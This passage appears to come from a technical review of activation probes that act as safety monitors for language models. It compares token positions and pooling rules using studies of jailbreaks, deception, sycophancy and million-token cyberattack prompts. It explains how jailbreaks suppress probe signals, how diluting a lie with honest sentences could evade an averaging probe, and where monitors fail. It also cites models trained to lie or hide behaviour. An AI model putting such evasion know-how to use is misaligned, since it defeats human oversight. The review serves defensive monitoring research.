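- PAIR, which rewrites the request to sound more innocent, suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both and looked much like a harmless prompt.

The harmfulness signal came back once the model began to reply. Chua and colleagues built new directions from the first 32 tokens of replies, and along these directions the replies to DAN and PAIR prompts looked like ordinary harmful replies. Replies to CodeAttack had a weaker signal but were still distinct from harmless ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. But the directions come from comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so they may only detect harmful text, whoever wrote it. Chua and colleagues also measured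 each attack at the token where its signal was strongest, which makes the recovery look more reliable than it would be at a fixed token.

A monitor only needs to detect harmful text, but the probe can't do so until the model has written part of the harmful reply.

Reading activations from the reply can also make a probe less accurate if it is meant to classify the request. *SafeSwitch* uses one probe to detect unsafe requests and another to predict whether the model will comply. Reading the activations after the model had written a few tokens improved the compliance probe but made the unsafe-request probe much less accurate. Activations at those tokens can still carry information from the whole request, but they also have to help predict the next words of the reply.

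### The model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their reply. A probe on the activations at these tokens might predict the reply early enough to stop it.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested a probe on harmful prompts from three safety benchmarks. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model write a reply from that point, and used the benchmark's own classifier to label the reply safe or unsafe. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the final token of each sentence, reduced to 50 numbers. Because all the prompts were harmful, the probe had to distinguish compliance from refusal, not just recognise harmful topics.

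On a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 tokens of reasoning, the probe had a higher F1 score than classifiers that read the reasoning text. F1 was calculated with safe replies as the positive class.

| Benchmark | Linear probe | Best text classifier in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 |

The reasoning text can mislead a reader because it often contains signs of both a safe and an unsafe reply. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions anyway. From activations after 20 sentences, the probe could predict the safety of a reply that the model wrote up to 50 sentences later.

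The probe's advantage was smaller on other models. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model, its F1 was 58.0, against 52.4 for the best text classifier. A text classifier did better than the probe on area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold (61.1 against 54.2).

A stronger language model may also get more information from the text. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4.1, its smaller version and o4-mini as monitors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used GPT-5.5 Pro to read the reasoning of models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for a deception probe that skipped the reasoning tokens. This comparison favours the text monitor, because Cooney and colleagues kept only transcripts in which the trained model's hidden belief was visible in its reasoning.

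### The words that make a claim true or false

Most truth probes read the last token of a statement. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 when they probed individual attention heads for truthfulness. Marks and Tegmark did too, and they had experimental support: changing the activations over a statement's last word and closing punctuation changed the model's answer. Later studies have often relied on a general argument instead. Poulis and colleagues, for example, read the final token because, they argue, causal attention ensures it has gathered information from the whole statement, though attention only makes this possible.

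Reading the last token works well on short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Here the last token comes right after the word that makes the statement true or false. In a chatbot's reply, the two can be far apart. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) gives the example of a reply that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city.

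Orgad and colleagues had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, with no restriction on answer length. They then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes were therefore trained to detect any error, whether or not the model had information that the answer was wrong. The researchers compared fixed token positions with the "exact answer tokens", those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct. In the Connecticut example, these are the tokens of "Hartford". They used validation data to choose the layer for each position.

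The table gives the AUROC on three of the datasets: trivia questions (TriviaQA), a test of gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and mathematics problems.

| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7B: trivia | Mistral-7B: Winobias | Mistral-7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: Winobias | Llama 3 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
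| Second-to-last token of the reply | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token did best in every column, but its AUROC gain over the best fixed position was 0.18 on Mistral's maths answers and only 0.02 on Llama's trivia answers. The token right after the answer did about as well as the answer's last token, which helps explain why the closing full stop works for short statements.

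The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose again towards the end. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer that question. It can't reflect the answer's wording, because the model hasn't written the answer yet.

Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find the exact answer tokens in each reply, which adds a step and some computation to deploying such a probe. The method also assumes that a reply has one short answer, but a reply that makes ten claims has ten candidates, and one that deceives by omission may have none. The probes also failed to generalise between tasks that need different skills, so reading the right token didn't produce a general truth detector.

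A probe at the answer may use information from the question, the answer, or both. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, separated these sources in 12 models. When they blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", the probe's output changed greatly in some cases and hardly at all in others. In the cases where it hardly changed, it also barely moved when they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone.

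When the probe's verdict depended on the question, the subject tended to be well known, and the models answered questions about well-known subjects more accurately. For obscure subjects, the probe relied more on the answer itself. This may be a weakness, because a signal that remains without the question may come from the answer's style, such as an unlikely-looking name, more than from any stored fact.

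### Is any fixed position right?

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that researchers can't know in advance which token to read. They list last-token reading among the flawed assumptions of earlier truth probes. The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until "Latvia", but they found that last-token probes gave confident verdicts on words such as "the", "city" and "of".

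Their own method learns which tokens matter. During training, it treats each statement as a bag of tokens with a single label, and assumes that a positive bag contains at least one positive token:

$$y_{\text{statement}} = \max_i\, y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ carries the signal and 0 otherwise. A first classifier learns from whole bags and scores every token. The method then labels the highest-scoring tokens as positive and the rest as negative, and trains a second classifier on these new labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train separate classifiers for true statements, false ones and ones that are neither, such as a claim about an invented city.

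Only tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia", can count as positive, and the method still relies on the training data to mark where that part begins. Marking it is easy in sentences built from a template and much harder in free conversation.

Another, narrower explanation for the confident scores on "the" and "city" is that a probe trained on last tokens wasn't trained on tokens from the middle of a sentence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and used them to score every token. Taking the highest score lowered AUROC, and the paper concludes that a direction fitted at the last token doesn't transfer to the others. This is a good reason to use a probe only at the kind of position it was trained on, but it doesn't show that the last token lacks the signal.

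Which punctuation mark ends the statement seems to matter less than the text before it. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction hardly changed when statements ended in a colon instead of a full stop. It changed much more when they added an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct.

Ending every statement with the same punctuation mark helps experiments by preventing a probe on the last token from using the identity of the final word. If two statements end in "France" and "Australia", the probe can tell them apart by those words alone. If both end in a full stop, any difference between the activations there must have come from earlier tokens through attention. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured this leak at layer 0, before the model has computed anything. AUROC averaged 0.534 over six models without the full stop and was exactly 0.5 with it. The leak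 is small, but the paper argues that the answer word can also make truth look simpler than it is, because the word occupies a single direction in the embeddings.

### Reading intent before the claim is complete

A probe for deceptive intent needs training examples in which the intent differs but the visible reply doesn't. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built such a dataset in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Many later studies have reused their design, known as instructed pairs. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, used pairs of truncated facts.

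In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) insert the same assistant reply, that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, after both an honest and a deceptive system prompt. The probe reads only the beginning of the reply, "The blue whale is the", and has to classify which system prompt came before it.

The probe can't read the system prompt, because the prompt reveals the label. Both conversations also use the same reply, so the probe can't tell them apart by the reply's wording. If the honest assistant wrote "largest" and the deceptive one wrote "smallest", the probe could learn to recognise false statements, or just the word "smallest", instead of deception.

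The better reason for cutting off the end of the reply is that a complete reply would make the label unreliable. If an assistant is told to deceive but says the blue whale is the largest mammal, it has told the truth, and its activations from "largest" onward may reflect the clash between the instruction and the statement. With the end cut off, as Bajwa and Poesio point out, the assistant could still complete the sentence truthfully or deceptively. Natarajan and colleagues instead say that the cut stops the probe from detecting whether the fact is true, but each fact appears once with each label, so its truth wouldn't help the probe to separate the two groups.

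Published accounts of the design differ on which tokens the probe reads. The last column of the table shows how each rule applies to "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." Each word counts as one token, and so does the full stop.

| Study | Part of the reply left out | Tokens used for training | What the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Last five tokens | All the remaining reply tokens | The blue whale is the |
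| Cooney and colleagues | Last five words | The last five tokens that remain | The blue whale is |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Last five words | All the remaining reply tokens, or only the last of them | The blue whale is |

The rules differ by only one word for this sentence, but for a longer fact, Cooney and colleagues' rule would also skip the beginning of the reply. Deleting the ending gives the same result as keeping it and ignoring its activations, because causal attention prevents the ending from affecting earlier tokens.

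Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that these differences are minor. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The token options included the first five tokens of the reply, all but the last five or ten, and the chat-template tokens alone. The choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of system prompts explained 70.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.3% and 71.0%.

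These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote 57 pairs of system prompts, including some controls unrelated to deception, but took all the token options from short replies of the same kind. The result is good evidence that the exact choice of reply tokens matters little within instructed pairs, but it isn't evidence about other choices, such as whether to read a request or the answer to it.

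The strong effect of the system prompt also points to a weakness in the design. Even when the reading span excludes the prompt, attention carries information from it into the reply. The prompt is the only difference between the two conversations, so any difference in the reply's activations must come from it. The probe may therefore learn to detect that the prompt mentioned deception rather than that the model intends to deceive.

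Cooney and colleagues found that an instructed-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a system prompt told or pressured the model to lie, but 0.52, close to chance, on models that were trained to hide a behaviour and had no such prompt. The missing prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the probe was also close to chance when a prompt produced one of the same hidden behaviours, denying knowledge of the user's gender. The probe also read different tokens in training and in these tests. It learned from unfinished facts, but in the tests it averaged its scores over the whole visible reply, including completed claims, which its training data had deliberately left out.

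## Turning many token scores into one

A probe that reads several tokens produces a score for each, and a pooling rule combines these into one score for the text. A long reply may contain a single false word, or it may be dangerous as a whole without any one word standing out. The same rule is unlikely to suit both cases.

### Six pooling rules

Let $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$ be a linear probe's score for token $t$, in a reading span of $T$ tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules. Leaving out constants, they are:

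| Pooling rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=0}^{W-1} s_{i+j}$ |
| Softmax-weighted mean | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, where $a_t = e^{s_t/\varphi} / \sum_u e^{s_u/\varphi}$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$, where $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}$ |

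The rolling mean averages the scores in a window of $W$ neighbouring tokens. The softmax rule gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the temperature $\varphi$ controls how much more. An attention probe learns a vector $q$ that determines each token's weight and a vector $v$ that determines what the token contributes to the score.

For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, because

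$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w \cdot h_t + b) = w \cdot \bar h + b$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. This isn't true of the maximum, or of a probe that is a small neural network.

The rules are closely related. A rolling window of one token gives the maximum, and a window as long as the text gives the mean. The softmax rule approaches the maximum as $\varphi$ shrinks and the mean as $\varphi$ grows. An attention probe gives the mean if $q$ is zero and the softmax rule if $q = w/\varphi$ and $v = w$, but it has twice as many weights to fit as a linear probe and has to learn from the training texts which tokens matter.

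The pooling rule also affects what the probe learns if it is used during training. With the mean, every token has the same small influence on the text's score, so a short harmful passage in a long text hardly affects training. With the maximum, the probe learns only from the highest-scoring token in each text.

### A worked example

Suppose a probe gives the eight tokens of a harmful text the scores −1, −1, −1, 5, 3, −1, −1, −1. The table shows the single score each rule produces for three texts: this one, the same text with 24 more tokens that each score −1, and a harmless text with 31 tokens that score −1 and one stray 5 in the middle.

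| Pooling rule | Harmful text, 8 tokens | Harmful text, 32 tokens | Harmless text, 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best two-token mean | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Softmax, $\varphi = 1$ | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Softmax, $\varphi = 5$ | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The extra tokens lower the mean from 0.25 to −0.69, so a threshold of 0 would catch the short harmful text but miss the long one. The maximum stays at 5, but it is also 5 for the harmless text. Only the two-token window clearly separates both harmful texts from the harmless one, because the high scores happen to be next to each other.

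With a temperature of 1, the softmax rule behaves much like the maximum. It even ranks the harmless text above the long harmful one, because the token that scores 3 takes some weight from the token that scores 5. At a temperature of 5, which McKenzie and colleagues used, it behaves more like the mean and has the same dilution problem. The effect of the temperature also depends on the size of the scores, so two probes that both use "softmax pooling" may pool very differently.

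The attention score can't be calculated from these numbers, because its weights come from a separate vector. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" pointed strongly to a high-stakes situation, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained all six kinds of probe on synthetic messages. They had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed messages that were ambiguous or whose label was too easy to guess from single words such as "minor". They tested the probes on six existing datasets, which included chatbot conversations, medical records, uses of software tools and attempts to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these too.

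Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Attention had the highest mean AUROC on the development data, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Using only the last token's score consistently gave poor results. On a set of medical dialogues, taking the maximum token score, or the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens, worked nearly as well as the best methods. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may determine the stakes in those dialogues, though the test split contains only 86 dialogues.

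They argue that the three leading rules did best because the stakes of a conversation often depend on every token, and only those rules take every token into account. The last token's activation can also draw on the whole text, so its poor results suggest that it doesn't contain all the relevant information in a form a linear probe can use.

The best rule also depended on the amount of training data. The mean did best with small training sets, but attention and softmax overtook it with more examples.

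Learned weights didn't prevent dilution or false positives. The attention probe's score could fall when a high-stakes request followed a harmless one, as in a prompt with a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then one for instructions on how to harass people on the streets. The probe also classified a question about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

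### When the last token does better

Bajwa and Poesio tested last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours in one 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives each probe's AUROC on data that differed from its training data.

| Probe | High stakes | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.687 | 0.879 | 0.696 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.679 |
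| Logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 0.847 | 0.571 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.722 |
| Attention | 0.755 | 0.861 | 0.685 |

The two last-token probes ranked lowest at detecting high-stakes conversations, which agrees with McKenzie and colleagues' results. Averaging ranked texts better overall, but at a 1% false-positive rate the logistic-regression probe caught 5.1% of high-stakes conversations with the mean and 5.5% with the last token. The attention probe caught 7.3% at the same false-positive rate.

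The order reversed for sycophancy, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute to the form of the replies. Each reply follows a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the sycophantic and honest versions differ only in the final answer. The last token comes just after that answer, so its activation can reflect the answer directly, while the mean mixes the few informative tokens with the many that are the same in both versions. The attention probe could learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it gave 38% of its weight to the answer token.

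The sycophancy result has a weakness that Bajwa and Poesio point out themselves. They didn't check how well the probes separate sycophantic agreement from honest agreement with a user who is right, so the scores may partly measure whether the reply repeats the user's claim. In the training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies are honest agreements. A detector that only noticed agreement would tie on those and get the rest right, giving it an AUROC of

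$$0.71 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.29 = 0.855$$

All the probes beat the simple detector on held-out examples of the same kind. The sycophancy column in the table comes from a separate set of arithmetic questions. If that set has a similar share of honest agreements, only two of the five probes beat the simple detector there, and only slightly. So the last token may be the best place to detect that the assistant agreed, which is easier than detecting sycophancy.

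For deception, the better pooling rule depended on how Bajwa and Poesio fitted the probe. Averaging raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.571 to 0.722 but slightly lowered that of the difference of means. One possible cause is that the training replies break off mid-sentence while the test replies are complete, so a last-token probe is trained on an arbitrary word inside a sentence and then scores the end of a finished answer. An average over the whole reply differs less between training and testing. This mismatch doesn't explain why the difference of means did so much better on the last token, but logistic regression has more freedom to fit peculiarities of its training tokens.

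### Truthfulness and sentiment

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares probes for truthfulness and sentiment, two properties that plausibly differ in how widely the evidence is spread across the text. The researchers tested the truthfulness probes on answers to questions designed to invite common misconceptions, and pooled only the answer's tokens. They tested the sentiment probes on the first 120 words of Yelp reviews, and pooled the whole review.

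| Property | Model | AUROC, last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

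In all three models, averaging lowered AUROC for truthfulness and raised it for sentiment. The paper suggests this is because sentiment is spread over the whole review. But the differences were small, and only the truthfulness losses on Llama and Gemma were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The losses with the maximum are much larger, but they are weak evidence of how good the rule could be, because the researchers scored every token with a direction fitted at the last one. They also tried the maximum with a direction fitted to averaged activations, and this was never better than the last token either. They didn't fit a direction to the individual tokens, which would have been a fairer test of the maximum. The mean doesn't have this problem, because they fitted a new direction to the averaged activations.

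### Harmful replies

For harmful replies, the best rule depended on which model had written the text. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained four kinds of probe at layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B, using 20,000 replies from a public safety dataset, half of them unsafe. They tested the probes on the model's own replies to jailbreak prompts, and on prompts and replies from two smaller models, which they fed to Qwen2.5-32B. All the probes used activations from the user's prompt as well as the reply, and the rolling mean used a window of 16 tokens.

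| Pooling rule | AUROC, own replies | AUROC, Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies | AUROC, Qwen3-4B's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Last token | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 |

On the model's own replies, all four rules scored within 0.02 of each other. On the smaller models' replies, the mean lost much of its accuracy and the rolling mean did best. The text from Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, included its chain of thought, which may have diluted any harmful passage. Dilution by reasoning text can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which wrote no separate reasoning. Guan and colleagues didn't test what caused the drop.

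The rolling mean also did best when the probes scored replies as the model wrote them. It detected 91% of harmful replies and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The mean detected about as many harmful replies but flagged 8.1% of safe ones.

Guan and colleagues trained the mean and last-token probes for up to 200 passes through the training data, but trained the rolling and attention probes for only one pass, at a tenth of the learning rate. The attention probe's low scores may therefore reflect too little training. The rolling probe's results on other models' text are more impressive because it was also trained for only one pass.

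Thresholds were unreliable for every rule. Guan and colleagues set them to flag 5% of safe replies, but on the test data the mean probe flagged 19.0% and the rolling probe 12.2%. They chose the thresholds using only 51 safe replies, so 5% was two or three replies.

A wider window or more windows might reduce false alarms from isolated words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that rules close to the maximum raise false alarms when harmless conversations contain technical terms from biology or chemistry. They average the scores in every 16-token window and take the mean of the eight highest windows, instead of weighting the windows by softmax. Their main measure is a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. For chemical weapons, the change raised this measure by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points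 on three models. On two of those models, the gains are about as large as the variation between training runs.

Their explanation is that a harmful verdict now needs high scores in several windows. But the windows overlap, and a single token belongs to up to 16 of them, so one very high token score can raise all eight of the top windows. Averaging within each window is the main protection against a single stray token. If a token scores 5 and its neighbours score −1, every window that contains it has a mean of −0.625, and averaging eight of those windows gives the same value. Windows that don't overlap would test the explanation more directly.

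### Honest sentences in a deceptive reply

A model that wants to get past a probe that averages could surround a lie with true statements. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, built a dataset to test this, in which many honest claims water down the deceptive ones. They combined it with four others, covering role-play, insider trading, deliberate underperformance on tests, and computer code with hidden backdoors. They didn't train new probes but used those that Apollo Research had published, and compared several ways of reading them:

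- the average over the whole reply
- the highest score in the reply
- the average over only the critical claim
- the score at a single token, the model's one-word answer to a question about its honesty.

Across the five datasets, none of the narrower readings did better on average than the mean score over the whole reply. With the best of Apollo's probes, the whole-reply mean had an average AUROC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of control texts. The single-token readings did worse. Parrack and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deception well in whole replies but poorly in individual statements.

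This is surprising if the evidence of a lie is in the lie itself, because reading only the critical claim should then have worked best. A likely explanation is that Apollo's probe was trained on instructed pairs, which use the same true words in both classes. It may therefore respond to a deceptive context present throughout the reply, even in the honest sentences. Those sentences would then dilute its signal much less than that of a probe that detects false statements.

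These figures are averages over all five datasets, so they don't show how much dilution alone reduces performance. A developer worried about dilution would need to plot the probe's score against the number of honest sentences added, separately for each pooling rule.

### Spread and concentrated evidence

In most of these results, averaging works best when the evidence is spread over the text, and selecting a few tokens works best when it is concentrated. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language tasks outside safety. Averaging or summing the activations beat using the last token for classification and for judging whether texts have similar meanings, while the last token was better for predicting the next word.

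Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose each token's score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a positive text raises $k$ of its $T$ scores by $\delta$. Averaging divides the total signal by $T$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{T}$, so the gap between positive and negative texts, measured in units of the noise, is

$$d = \frac{k\,\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

and the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to a text of 400 tokens. In one case a single token's score rises by $3\sigma$, and in the other every token's score rises by $0.15\sigma$. The figures for the maximum are approximate.

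| What the probe uses | AUROC, one token raised by $3\sigma$ | AUROC, all 400 raised by $0.15\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| One token, chosen correctly in advance | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The maximum does better than the mean when the evidence is concentrated, but much worse than reading the right token. The highest of 400 noisy scores is typically about $3\sigma$ even in a negative text, so a token raised by real evidence hardly stands out. Developers can read the right token directly when they already know its position, as in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where the informative word is always at the end.

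A rolling mean is a compromise for when the evidence fills a short passage whose location is unknown. If the window is about as long as the passage, the mean averages out much of the noise without including the rest of the text.

In practice, averaging removes less noise than the formula predicts, because neighbouring tokens share context and their errors are correlated. The calculation also leaves out the model's attention, which can already have collected evidence from the whole text at the last token. When it has, the last token can work well even for evidence spread across the text.

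Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, may have found such a case. Deciding whether a described situation breaks a written regulation should require both the situation and the rule, which are spread over the text. A difference-of-means probe that read only the final token still had an AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation. But the probe did just as well when the researchers deleted the rule or swapped it for another, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.896. The probe seems to detect that something bad happened, which is an easier task than the one its labels describe.

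Guan and colleagues' tests on other models' text are a clearer exception. The task and the probes stayed the same, but the mean fell from the best rule to the worst on one model's replies. The spread of evidence across tokens can therefore depend on the source of the text as well as the property, so a developer can't choose a rule from the property alone.

Learned attention can imitate both averaging and selection, but it does not always beat simpler methods. It was the strongest of four safety probes in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), ahead of mean pooling, softmax pooling and a small neural network applied to averaged activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, an attention probe trained on unbalanced data was consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling, often by a wide margin. The paper attributes this to the probe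 having to learn both which tokens to read and how to score them from few examples of the rarer class.

Probes need so little compute that compute is not a good reason to avoid any of these rules. Guan and colleagues estimate that even the attention probe needs only about four times as many operations as the mean.

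## Long inputs and replies checked as they are written

A deployed probe may have to check a prompt of a million tokens or stop a harmful reply before the model has finished writing it. In both cases, the pooling rule matters more than it does for short, complete texts.

### Two errors that grow with length

Averaging token scores severely dilutes a short harmful passage in a very long text. If harmful tokens score 5 and all others score −1, a harmful request of 100 tokens raises the mean score of a million-token prompt from −1 to only −0.9994. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the means of harmless texts vary by far more than 0.0006.

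A probe that uses the maximum has the opposite problem. Every extra token gives it another chance to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token misfires independently with probability $p$, the probe flags a harmless text of $n$ tokens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the rate is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. To keep the rate at 1% for a million tokens, $p$ would have to be about one in a hundred million, which is hard even to measure.

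In practice, false positives are not independent. A harmless discussion of computer security may set off the probe many times, while a cooking blog may never set it off, so the share of flagged texts grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested how reply length affects false alarms, using replies from three models with about 8 billion parameters. They sorted the safe replies by length into five equal groups and ran two detectors that score a reply as the model writes it. On one of their two datasets, both detectors made most of their false alarms in the longest group, but the pattern was less clear on the other. Long replies may also differ from short ones in content, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole effect.

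One of the detectors was Kelp, an earlier design that Garg and colleagues reimplemented. On all six combinations of model and dataset, Kelp flagged more safe replies when an alarm at any token counted than when only its classification of the finished reply counted. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the share of safe replies flagged rose from 2.6% to 7.5%.

The other detector, TRACE, gives each token a risk $q_i$ and adds these up as

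$$R_t = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

This has the same form as the false-alarm formula, and $R_t$ can never fall. But TRACE trains on the final value of $R_t$, so a safe reply that slowly accumulates risk raises the training loss. TRACE's false-alarm rate was lower during writing than on finished replies in five of the six combinations.

### Google's tests on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes trained on short prompts work on very long ones. Their cyberattack probes read the user's input at a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash.

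The researchers built long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding ordinary coding requests with the code of related software projects. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start of similar code, at the end, or just before the last project. They removed 1,711 of 2,147 candidate attacks because the underlying requests matched ones in the short training data.

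| Probe | Training text | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Short | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Short | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | Short | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | Short | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention with rolling windows | Short | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention | Short and long | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The linear mean probe flagged 0.87% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts, so at this threshold it hardly distinguished them. All the miss rates for probes trained on short text are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 attacks. If so, the better probes differed by only a few missed attacks: the rolling-window probe missed seven, the moving-average probe four and MultiMax one. The false-alarm rates come from 812 harmless prompts, so 1.23% is ten prompts and 13.55% is 110.

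The attention probe's failure is more surprising, because it can learn to give harmful tokens more weight. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long text, but in these results the attention probe raised none on harmless prompts and missed most attacks. It missed them because, under the softmax function, every added token takes some weight away from the others. A harmful passage of 100 tokens needs attention scores that are higher by $\ln(1{,}000/100) \approx 2.3$ to get half the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens. Among a million ordinary tokens, its scores have to be higher by $\ln(1{,}000{,}000/100) \approx 9.2$. The attacks used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens, so training did not require the probe to learn such a large gap.

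The moving-average probe starts as an ordinary linear probe trained with the mean. When it checks a new text, it updates a running score at each token,

$$e_t = \gamma s_t + (1-\gamma)\,e_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the token's score, and takes the highest $e_t$. Kramár and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so the newest token contributes half the running score and the last three contribute seven-eighths. The probe therefore behaves almost like one that takes the maximum, and it gets the false alarms to match.

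Even with a different threshold, the moving-average probe had higher rates of both false alarms and missed attacks on long prompts than the rolling-window probe had at its original threshold. The researchers normally chose thresholds by giving a missed attack a weight of 5 and a false alarm on an ordinary prompt a weight of 50. When they cut the weight on missed attacks to 1, the moving-average probe flagged only 4.19% of long harmless prompts but missed 4.76% of long attacks.

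Training the attention probe on long text worked well, but it took 22 times as much compute. At one layer of a model as wide as Llama 3 70B, the activations for a single million-token text take up about 16 GB. The activations for the long training set didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out during training.

### MultiMax and rolling-window attention

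Kramár and colleagues designed two pooling rules to avoid dilution without training on long text. MultiMax works as follows:

1. A small two-layer neural network converts each token's activation into a vector $y_j$ of 100 numbers.
2. Each of ten "heads" has its own learned vector $v_h$ and gives every token the score $v_h \cdot y_j$.
3. Each head keeps only its highest score in the text.
4. The probe adds up the ten highest scores.

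In a formula, the score is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{10} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

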